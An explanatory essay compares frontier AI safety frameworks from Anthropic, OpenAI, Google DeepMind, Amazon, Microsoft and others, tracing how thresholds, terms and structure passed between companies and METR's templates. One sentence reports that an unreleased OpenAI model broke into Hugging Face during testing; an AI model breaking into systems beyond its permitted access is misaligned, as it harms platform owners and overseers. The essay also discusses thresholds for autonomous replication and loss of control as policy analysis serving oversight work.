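# How Later AI Safety Frameworks Reused the Terms and Structure of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

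## Three original frameworks and the firms that followed

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. Frontier models are those at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Severe risks are those on the scale of mass casualties or loss of control over AI, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI research that runs faster than anyone can supervise. Companies mostly handle bias, bad advice and other everyday harms under separate policies.

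Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first three AI safety frameworks, in 2023 and 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The nine later frameworks share a lot of vocabulary with the first three, but they may not make the same promises, because a company can adopt a term without the obligation attached to it in the original.

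Companies write safety frameworks because they don't know what a new model will be able to do until they test it, often with a launch already planned. In a framework, they try to decide how they will respond before they see the test results.

### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a written description of a level of model ability that would alarm a company. For example, a company worried about biological weapons might set the threshold at a model that can help someone with one undergraduate biology course make a dangerous pathogen.

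To test whether a new model has reached the threshold, testers might give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and a search engine, then compare how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in for the real task. The gap between the groups is the uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful task compared with other available tools. If both groups do equally well, the uplift is zero, even if the model knows a lot of biology. Uplift also depends on which tools are chosen for comparison, so a model can offer large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over a rival's model released last month.

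Safeguards are the measures a company takes in response. They include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets access, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Together, these pieces form an if-then commitment, such as "If the model gives novices this much help, we will not release it until these safeguards work." A company can leave either the trigger or the consequence vague.

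OpenAI (2023) adopted a rule of this form in its first framework. Testers would grade a model low, medium, high or critical in each risk area, once without safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and once with them (the post-mitigation score). A model would score high if its help let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological threat. OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below.

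OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This designation required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

### The three source frameworks

Anthropic came first, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. Its distinctive idea was a series of AI Safety Levels, which required stricter security and deployment measures as models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta", which rated each of its tracked risk categories on a scale from low to critical. Google DeepMind (2024) published Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It organised the framework around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe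 harm.

All three companies were open to others using their approaches. In its running notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) says its goal for the first year was to offer an example that others "might draw inspiration from", and that it wants risk governance to be "exportable". In the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI credited other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. The three frameworks were therefore not all developed independently, since OpenAI was aware of Anthropic's approach when it wrote its own.

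All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic changed what it promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, a full rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It cites a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one careful developer pauses while others continue. Anthropic also no longer builds its recommendations around AI Safety Levels, and instead asks for a strong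 argument that a given system is safe.

Google DeepMind's current framework is its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April. OpenAI's newest edition under the original name is its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which has three tracked categories and keeps only the High and Critical thresholds. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which supplements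 the Preparedness Framework by explaining how the company's practices line up with new legal requirements.

Release dates limit what a later framework could have copied. A company that published in February 2025 could have worked from Anthropic's Version 2.0 (October 2024), OpenAI's Beta and Google DeepMind's Version 1.0. It could not have used OpenAI's Version 2 unless someone showed it a draft. Google DeepMind released its own Version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, too late to influence much of what other firms published that month. The right comparison for a later framework is the text that was public at the time, even if the original company has since dropped the wording.

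### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

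Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says the companies would do so "where they have not done so already", so the three that already had frameworks could count them.

The full text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered commitments. The first four carry most of the weight:

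1. Assess the risks of frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Explain how the company chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them.
3. Describe the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
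4. Set out what happens if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The remaining four cover continued investment in these methods, internal roles and resources, public reporting, and an explanation of how outsiders take part, if they do. Firms may leave information out of their public reports if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

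These commitments were voluntary and loose. Companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly. They could define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people used the model. The governments did not prescribe a name for thresholds, a number of risk levels or a list of dangerous capabilities.

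That looseness helps in tracing where wording came from. A promise to halt development in extreme cases that appears in two frameworks may come from the Seoul commitments, but a shared label like "critical capability" can't, because the phrase isn't in them. The Seoul text may itself draw on the earlier frameworks. When it was announced, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework".

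### The later frameworks

The table lists the nine frameworks that followed the original three. Its last two columns are based on METR's December 2025 comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and R&D for research and development.

| Company | Framework | First published | Risk areas | Capability thresholds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic (US coding start-up) | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Cyberoffense, AI R&D, autonomous replication, biological weapons | Yes |
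| Naver (South Korean internet company) | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Loss of control, misuse | No |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks | Yes |
| G42 (Emirati technology group) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity | Yes |
| Cohere (Canadian developer) | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Malicious use, harmful outputs | No |
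| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | CBRN, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, automated AI R&D | Yes |
| xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes |
| NVIDIA (chip maker) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Early 2025 | Cyber offense, CBRN, persuasion, large-scale unlawful discrimination | No |

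Some of these frameworks have changed too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, dated 14 July 2025, and an xAI framework dated 20 August 2025. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta and xAI were also among the companies that published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

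Most of the dates fall close to the Paris deadline. I give that some weight because companies that publish within days of each other have little chance to copy from each other's finished texts. Where the February 2025 frameworks resemble one another, it is more likely that several companies had read the same older document or had talked before publication.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, named six signatories that had not published one as of December 2025: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. The last two, both Chinese developers, joined after the Seoul summit, as did Magic and NVIDIA. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. So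 ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework of the promised kind, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had done so before the summit.

### Telling borrowing from coincidence

A later company can borrow a word, a structure or a duty, and it can take any one of these without the others.

Reused words are the easiest to spot. Amazon calls its thresholds Critical Capability Thresholds, one word different from Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Structure is how the parts fit together, such as a scale of risk grades for each risk area or a table that pairs each capability with a level of security. The duty is what the company must actually do, and it is the same duty only if both the trigger and the consequence are the same. Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, a model with a post-mitigation score above medium (the trigger) could not be deployed (the consequence).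 Another company could copy OpenAI's words and structure but take on a much weaker duty if it adopted all four grades in the same order and let an executive decide case by case what a "high" score means for release.

Three kinds of evidence can support a claim of borrowing. At minimum, the version of the supposed source that contains the shared feature must be older than the framework that supposedly borrowed it. This proves very little on its own, because Anthropic's policy is older than all the others. Distinctive shared wording is stronger evidence, especially if the wording is odd. In 2023, OpenAI illustrated its critical grade for weapons by comparison with a novel "CDC Class A biological agent", a reference to an American public health classification. Two companies would be unlikely to choose that phrase independently, but both could easily choose "severe risk". Acknowledgement is the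 most direct evidence, but companies tend to credit a general approach, as OpenAI did with Responsible Scaling Policies, and rarely a particular clause.

Two frameworks may instead share a feature because both took it from a common source. Possible sources include the Seoul commitments, METR, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and, since 2025, the law. Some are older than AI policy. Security teams were rating software flaws as low, medium, high or critical years before OpenAI rated models that way. A shared feature that already appears in one of these sources is weak evidence of copying between two companies, even when the dates are consistent with it. The case for direct borrowing is good when the feature is specific, appears in one earlier framework, and is absent from any common source.

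## How the wording passed between companies

Anthropic published the first of these policies, but the idea came from METR. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with "originating and spearheading" a framework that "inspired our approach".

METR published its own account a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) divides a good policy into five components:

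- **Limits:** which observations would show that it is unsafe to keep making models more capable.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether the company is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits before the protections are ready.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the company is keeping its promises.

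METR offered sample language for each component and said it had been consulting with several parties. So from the start, a company could have picked up METR's wording from a web page or from a conversation.

At least one of METR's terms can be traced to a company's policy. In the same post, METR used "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, to mean an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. METR later recorded that Magic's policy listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)" among its threats. The two organisations are unlikely to have come up with both the phrase and the abbreviation independently.

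In the first footnote to Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind cites METR's post, the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, and a British government paper. It also thanks METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling". That label matches the first of nine practices in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. By Version 3.0, in September 2025, Google DeepMind had added the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports to the footnote.

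OpenAI credited Responsible Scaling Policies in 2023, so all three source frameworks acknowledge earlier work. A company that borrowed from Google DeepMind may have picked up some of METR's thinking without reading METR's work.

### METR's list and its first template

In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, METR published the first edition of *Common Elements*. *Common Elements* lists eight components that the three source frameworks shared: threat models, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, full elicitation of a model's abilities, the timing of evaluations, accountability and updates. "Elicitation" means getting a model's best performance during testing, so that the company does not underestimate the model's abilities.

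METR illustrated the components with passages from the three frameworks, including OpenAI's complete scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, from low to critical. A company with a February deadline could see in one document how the three earlier companies had phrased each part. This makes it harder to show that a later firm copied OpenAI directly, because its staff may have read OpenAI's sentences in METR's collection.

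In March 2025, METR checked whether the nine later policies contained the components it had found in the first three. They often did, but companies that had used the 2024 list to draft their policies would naturally score well on that check.

METR also wrote a draft for companies to fill in, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, meant for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. A company using it first runs cheap tests on public benchmarks. If a model scores above the limits the company has filled in, the framework requires fuller evaluations and stricter safeguards. The draft also has blanks for the responsible team, the committee and the outside auditor.

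Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has a similar two-stage design and some very similar sentences. Microsoft screens its most advanced models on general benchmarks for reasoning, planning and software engineering, then does a "deeper capability assessment" of any that show frontier capabilities.

| Subject | METR's template | Microsoft, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eliciting full ability | "prompted and scaffolded", "a multi-agent setup", "whatever tools and plugins will maximize" | "prompted and scaffolded", "a multi-agent setup", "whichever tools and plugins will maximize" |
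| Whom security must stop | "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats" | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |
| Standard of effort | "a good-faith attempt to determine what capabilities our models could have" | "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model" |
| Changes to the policy | "Updates will be made public at the same time that we adopt them" | "updates will be made public at the same time as we adopt them" |

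Any one of these could be chance, but all four together, in documents on the same subject, almost certainly mean that the texts are related. The direction of borrowing is harder to establish. Microsoft dates its framework to 8 February 2025 and does not name METR in it. METR's template is undated, but METR probably wrote it between December 2024 and March 2025, because it cites work from December 2024 and links to the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements*, which METR replaced in March 2025. Either text could therefore have come first, or both could descend from something older, such as the sample language that METR had offered since 2023. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft's drafters used METR's wording in some form, since METR wrote it for companies to use, but the documents don't prove it.

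Microsoft's framework is weaker than METR's template in places where the sentences nearly match. Under the template, a committee must review and approve any change to the policy at least two weeks before the company adopts it. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption, with no minimum period, and the company promises to publish them at once "where appropriate". The template also provides for a yearly outside audit and for a third party to approve the safety argument before a company trains a more capable model. Microsoft has internal audit and board oversight, and involves outside experts in evaluations "as appropriate".

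Some of the wording in Microsoft's framework also closely matches Google DeepMind's Version 1.0, and in this case the dates show which came first. In May 2024, Google DeepMind described a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". Microsoft used the same thirteen words nine months later for its critical level of autonomy. Both companies also mention "access control list hygiene" and "high-trust developer environments" with hardened, tamper-resistant workstations. These phrases are specific enough to rule out coincidence, though Microsoft's staff may have taken them either directly from Google DeepMind's framework or from an adviser's notes.

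### What the companies acknowledge

Two of the later companies name their advisers. Amazon thanks METR "for feedback during the development of this Framework". G42 says it developed its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. G42 says in its press release that insights from both groups helped shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies.

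At least four of the twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and G42, have publicly credited METR's help. METR is therefore the best-documented link between the companies, but that doesn't make it responsible for what they wrote. A company may ignore many of an adviser's comments on a draft, and neither Amazon nor G42 identifies which passages METR influenced.

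Amazon identifies more precisely what it took from the Frontier Model Forum. It uses the word "uplift" in its threshold for weapons, and a footnote cites the Forum's taxonomy of safety evaluations, which sorts and names the kinds of tests companies run. Amazon cites the same taxonomy for "safeguards evaluation", a test of whether protections work once the company has applied them. Anthropic and OpenAI had been measuring the same kind of risk since 2023, but Amazon cites the Forum as the source of its definitions for both terms.

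### The Frontier Model Forum's account of agreement

In June 2025 the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Half of the companies with frameworks therefore had a regular place to discuss them, and could have learned each other's terms there before publishing anything.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) reports that the six members' thresholds are typically "slight variations on the same core". The shared question is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum says the finding came from discussions among its members and outside biosafety experts.

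The Forum has an interest in showing that its members agree, so the most useful part of the paper is an appendix that quotes their wording. The thresholds cover similar subjects but would not all trigger at the same point. Anthropic compared a model with the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compared a model with "other publicly available research or tools" and gave no year. Because free tools have improved since 2021, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

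The thresholds also differ in how much expertise they assume the person receiving help has. Amazon's threshold covers anyone who is not an expert in the subject, while Anthropic's covers people with a basic background in science or engineering. Microsoft rates help with a known weapon as high risk if it gives a meaningful boost to someone with that kind of education, and as critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill.

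All six companies qualify uplift with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these words are ambiguous and require developers to use judgment. If one company's testers call a 20 percent improvement in novices' success "material" and another's require a doubling, the two companies can publish nearly identical sentences and reach opposite decisions about the same model. "Slight variations" fairly describes the language, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the companies would act alike.

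A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) similarly grouped Google's Critical Capability Levels, Amazon's Critical Capability Thresholds and the "capability thresholds" of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft under one name, "enabling capability thresholds". The report separates these from the test a company later applies to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to proceed. That distinction is useful because a company can define the dangerous ability carefully and say almost nothing about what counts as adequate protection.

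Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cites this report among the Forum publications that the company contributes to and learns from. The citation is somewhat circular, since the Forum based its report on members' existing frameworks, including Microsoft's from 2025. The report did not visibly change Microsoft's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, which have the same wording in the 2025 and 2026 editions.

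### When two texts share an adviser

A common adviser can make even publication dates misleading.

Amazon's weapons threshold, from February 2025, describes a model capable of "providing expert-level, interactive instruction" to a non-expert. Six months later, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) described a model that can provide "expert-level, interactive guidance" to non-experts. METR may have borrowed the phrase from Amazon, which published first, but it could also have originated with METR, which gave Amazon feedback while Amazon was writing its framework. Magic had also used "expert-level guidance" in its policy. Establishing where the phrase came from would require seeing the drafts or asking the people who wrote them.

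G42 sorts its safeguards into numbered Deployment Mitigation Levels and Security Mitigation Levels. Google DeepMind had published two such sets of levels, one for deployment and one for security, nine months earlier. The design very likely started with Google DeepMind, and G42 could have found it there or heard about it from METR or SaferAI.

Sometimes the shared wording comes from a legal text. In 2026 Microsoft added "loss of control" and "harmful manipulation" to its tracked capabilities, with definitions close to those in METR's 2025 template. Both documents refer to whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. METR based its template mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Microsoft's change log lists the same code as a reason for its revision. The code is enough to explain the resemblance, even if Microsoft never read the template.

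Researchers can often find where a phrase first appeared in public, but it is much harder to find out whose document a drafter was reading. Amazon is a rare case of a company disclosing both, for its definition of uplift.

### The value and the risk of shared terms

METR wanted companies to learn from each other. In 2023 it hoped that several would adopt AI safety policies within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise those policies, and that the tested practices would later help governments write better rules. Comparison is much easier when companies divide the subject in the same way, because a reader who finds the security requirements in one framework can look for the same part in the next and notice if it is missing.

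Shared terms also matter to the companies because some of their promises depend on what rivals do. As the Frontier Model Forum described the frameworks in mid-2025, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protections, and Anthropic had a related provision. Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. To apply such a clause, a company must judge whether a rival's model has reached an equivalent level of danger, which is hard if each firm defines the levels differently. Common definitions would make that judgment easier to check, though they would not stop a company from using the clause to loosen its safeguards.

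A template may make it easy to produce something that merely looks like a safety policy. METR intended adoption of an RSP to be "a strong and reliable signal" that a company would recognise danger and respond to it, but that signal is less reliable if a company can send it by filling in a form. In 2023, METR was already concerned about "lack of fidelity" when people explained what such a policy must do.

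METR's pre-frontier template leaves most of the hard thinking to the company that fills it in. METR supplies the heading "Chem-bio weapons assistance" but leaves the definition blank. It puts bracketed placeholders where the company should describe how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk, both of which the Seoul commitments require. METR warns that the template's later stages may be inadequate for companies at the frontier. In its 2025 template, which it released into the public domain, METR cautions that the listed safeguards "may not actually be sufficient".

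These drafts are still useful, because without them a small developer with no policy team might write nothing, or only a page of principles with no thresholds. METR's templates are also stricter in several respects than what companies published, so a firm that followed one closely would have made stricter commitments than Microsoft did.

Microsoft's framework uses the term "safety buffer" without the meaning Google DeepMind had given it. Google DeepMind had used the term for a margin built into its tests so that they flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. Under the heading "Post-mitigation capability assessment and safety buffer", Microsoft promises to re-test models after applying safeguards and to pause if it cannot reduce a risk enough, but it describes no margin. Microsoft kept the heading in 2026.

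## Critical capability thresholds at Google DeepMind and Amazon

The safety buffer that Microsoft mentioned in a heading is part of Google DeepMind's method for deciding when a model has become dangerous. Amazon's thresholds have almost the same name as Google DeepMind's, but Amazon left out much of the method.

### How Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains how Google DeepMind sets its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Researchers look for the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk field, then work out the minimal abilities it would need to play a part in that harm. Those abilities become the CCL.

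The biology thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) illustrate how the company chooses CCLs. Many dangerous pathogens are out of amateurs' reach because amateurs don't know which ones could do great harm, or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model could supply that knowledge by suggesting attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. The company therefore set a CCL at the point where a model is "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". A model can reach this threshold by removing the obstacle that stops people today, even if it can't carry out an attack itself.

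Google DeepMind used this method to identify seven CCLs in May 2024: two each for biology, cyberattacks and machine learning research, and one for autonomy. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

If the researchers overlook a path to disaster, this method sets no threshold for it. Google DeepMind published a short rationale for each CCL but not the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't check whether a lesser ability would have been enough to cause the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) adds that the company chose its CCLs to be conservative, and that it is unclear how far these capabilities would translate into real-world harm.

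### Early warnings and the safety buffer

A model can improve a lot between a developer's tests. To account for this, Google DeepMind set out in 2024 to design "early warning evaluations", which a model would "pass" before it reached a critical capability level (CCL), so a pass would be a warning sign. The company aimed to run them after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and every time effective compute grew sixfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

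Suppose a model would reach a CCL at 50 units of effective compute, and the company tests at 10 units and again at 60. A test that flags only models already at the CCL would not flag the model at 10 units, and by 60 the model would have passed the CCL. To avoid this, the test needs a safety buffer of a factor of six, so that it flags any model with more than a sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the CCL, or about 8 units here.

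*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the buffer as at least sixfold effective compute. Google DeepMind used the looser word "adequate" in the main text of its framework.

To set an early warning threshold at the right level, a company has to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at something it still fails to do. Dragan and colleagues pointed to early research on measuring that distance and to predictions from expert forecasters. Google DeepMind had not yet defined the tests it would use when the framework came out.

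Version 2.0 replaced the "pass" condition with an "alert threshold", a term Google DeepMind still uses in Version 3.1, from April 2026. The company no longer uses the sixfold and three-month intervals. It now does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups. It repeats the assessment for a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

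Google DeepMind now sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical capability levels (CCLs) and can base them on expert judgment as well as test scores. If a model triggers an alert but is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original test was too easy. But it lets Google DeepMind decide how large the buffer before the CCL should be, and outsiders can no longer hold the company even to a testing interval.

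Google DeepMind has also removed the figures from its CCLs. In 2024, one of the thresholds for AI research gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as its example. In February 2025 the example became a doubling of the rate of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024, and a cyber threshold required attackers' costs to fall by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind dropped both figures that September, and its cyber CCL now requires enough uplift "for additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to what the company is worried about, but much harder for anyone else to check.

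### What Amazon kept and what it left out

Amazon has three Critical Capability Thresholds, one each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It defines them as capabilities "that have the potential to cause significant harm to the public if misused". The name is the best evidence that Amazon borrowed from Google DeepMind. Amazon also begins each threshold with "AI at this level will be capable of", although it has no system of levels. This phrase would fit Google DeepMind's framework better and may also be borrowed, but it is too common to prove that.

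Amazon's choice of domains is weaker evidence that it drew on Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had an autonomy threshold, which Amazon's framework lacks, and its weapons thresholds covered only biology. Anthropic's October 2024 policy is a closer match, with thresholds for all CBRN weapons and for AI research, plus a commitment to investigate cyber operations. Google DeepMind's Version 2.0 also covers Amazon's three domains, but it came out only days before Amazon's framework. Amazon could have taken its list from any of these, or from METR's summary of what the early policies had in common.

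Amazon also kept the link between thresholds and safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must apply safety measures, which stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability, and security measures, which protect the model's weights and guardrails. Google DeepMind had divided its mitigations in much the same way.

Amazon does not explain how it arrived at its thresholds. It promises to work with governments, experts and other companies on threat modelling, but its framework describes nothing equivalent to Google DeepMind's search for paths to harm and the minimal abilities they require.

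Amazon's framework also has no alert threshold or stated margin. Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer limits of what a model can do, and chooses tests "as closely correlated to the Critical Capability Thresholds as possible", which are meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold. Amazon tests during training and again before major updates, so it may catch a model early. But a model that falls just short still counts as below the threshold, even if users are likely to find better ways of using it within a few months.

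Google DeepMind now recommends a security level for each CCL, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Higher levels correspond to more capable attackers. Version 3.1 recommends "2+" for weapons, cyber and manipulation, 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and 4 for models that can automate it. Amazon sets no such levels. Its security appendix fills three of the framework's eight pages with current practices, such as encryption and hardware login tokens, and describes them as a baseline for more advanced measures still in development. The appendix doesn't say which security measures any particular threshold would add.

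This omission seems more significant now than it did at the time. In May 2024 Google DeepMind listed five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, but it did not assign them to particular CCLs until Version 2.0. However, Anthropic had already paired its thresholds with security standards in 2024, so Amazon had a model to follow.

Amazon does not appear to have revised its framework since February 2025. METR included several companies' updated policies in its December 2025 comparison but quoted Amazon's original wording. Amazon had promised to review the framework at least annually, which made the first review due by February 2026, but to change the text only "as necessary". It could therefore have held that review without publishing anything new.

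### The weapons and cyber thresholds

The table compares thresholds for helping people make weapons. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows use their 2025 wording, but both companies had published similar thresholds before Amazon did.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Degree of help | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A non-expert | "Other means" | Significant | Developing a known biological threat |
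| Amazon, February 2025 | A non-expert | Other public research or tools | Material | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | A novice with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background | Online resources of 2023 | Significant | Creating or obtaining a CBRN weapon, and deploying it |
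| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm | Severe harm from a CBRN attack |

Amazon's threshold requires the most complete result, because the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. If a model could enable a novice to produce the agent but couldn't help spread it, it could cross OpenAI's threshold and remain below Amazon's. Anthropic's threshold also mentions deployment, but it requires only significant help, which is a lower bar than reliable success.

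Another gap is that Amazon's weapons threshold covers only help to non-experts. A model that was useless to beginners but could help a virologist design a new pathogen would not cross it. In 2024 Google DeepMind had a separate CCL for models that could significantly enable someone with a PhD or more to develop a novel biological threat, and OpenAI's scale covered help to experts too. Google DeepMind has since dropped that CCL, though its current wording could still cover a skilled person with a small budget.

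Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but it doesn't make clear whether other companies' AI models also count. If they do, each release of a capable model would make the threshold harder to reach. Google DeepMind settled this question in September 2025 by specifying a baseline without generative AI. It considers other companies' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

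Amazon's cyber threshold is easier to compare with the others. The model must give a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, material uplift so that they can discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The comparison is again with public research and tools. Amazon specifies no victim or scale of damage.

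In 2024 Google DeepMind defined its two critical capability levels for cybersecurity by the attacks a model could carry out or enable. A model would reach one level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. It would reach the other if it enabled an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupted critical national infrastructure.

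Some models would cross Amazon's threshold before Google DeepMind's CCL, because helping a trained person find a new vulnerability takes less capability than helping an amateur shut down a power grid. But a model that automated crude attacks using known flaws could reach the CCL without crossing Amazon's threshold, since it would have discovered nothing new. OpenAI's high grade in 2023 required a model to find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, so Amazon could respond earlier, while a person was still doing part of the work. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. I don't think Amazon's cyber standard was clearly weaker than those it could have copied.

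### Amazon's threshold for AI research

To cross the threshold for automated AI research, a model must be able to replace human researchers and automate every stage of making frontier models, from research to deployment. The threshold also requires that the new models "will pose severe risk", for instance by speeding up the development of weapons.

In 2024, Google DeepMind had two critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research. A model would reach the lower level if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, and the higher level if it could automate all of that research for much less than human researchers cost. Microsoft later reused the wording of the higher level. Amazon has an equivalent of the higher level but not of the lower one.

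If a model tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at a laboratory while people still chose the experiments, it would reach Google DeepMind's lower critical capability level. It could also cross Anthropic's 2024 threshold, which covered either fully automating an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerating AI progress. OpenAI's high grade in 2023 covered a model that could do open-ended machine learning work that was a significant step towards self-improvement. None of these required the model to replace the whole research staff. At Amazon, a model could greatly speed up research without reaching the threshold, as long as the company still needed its researchers.

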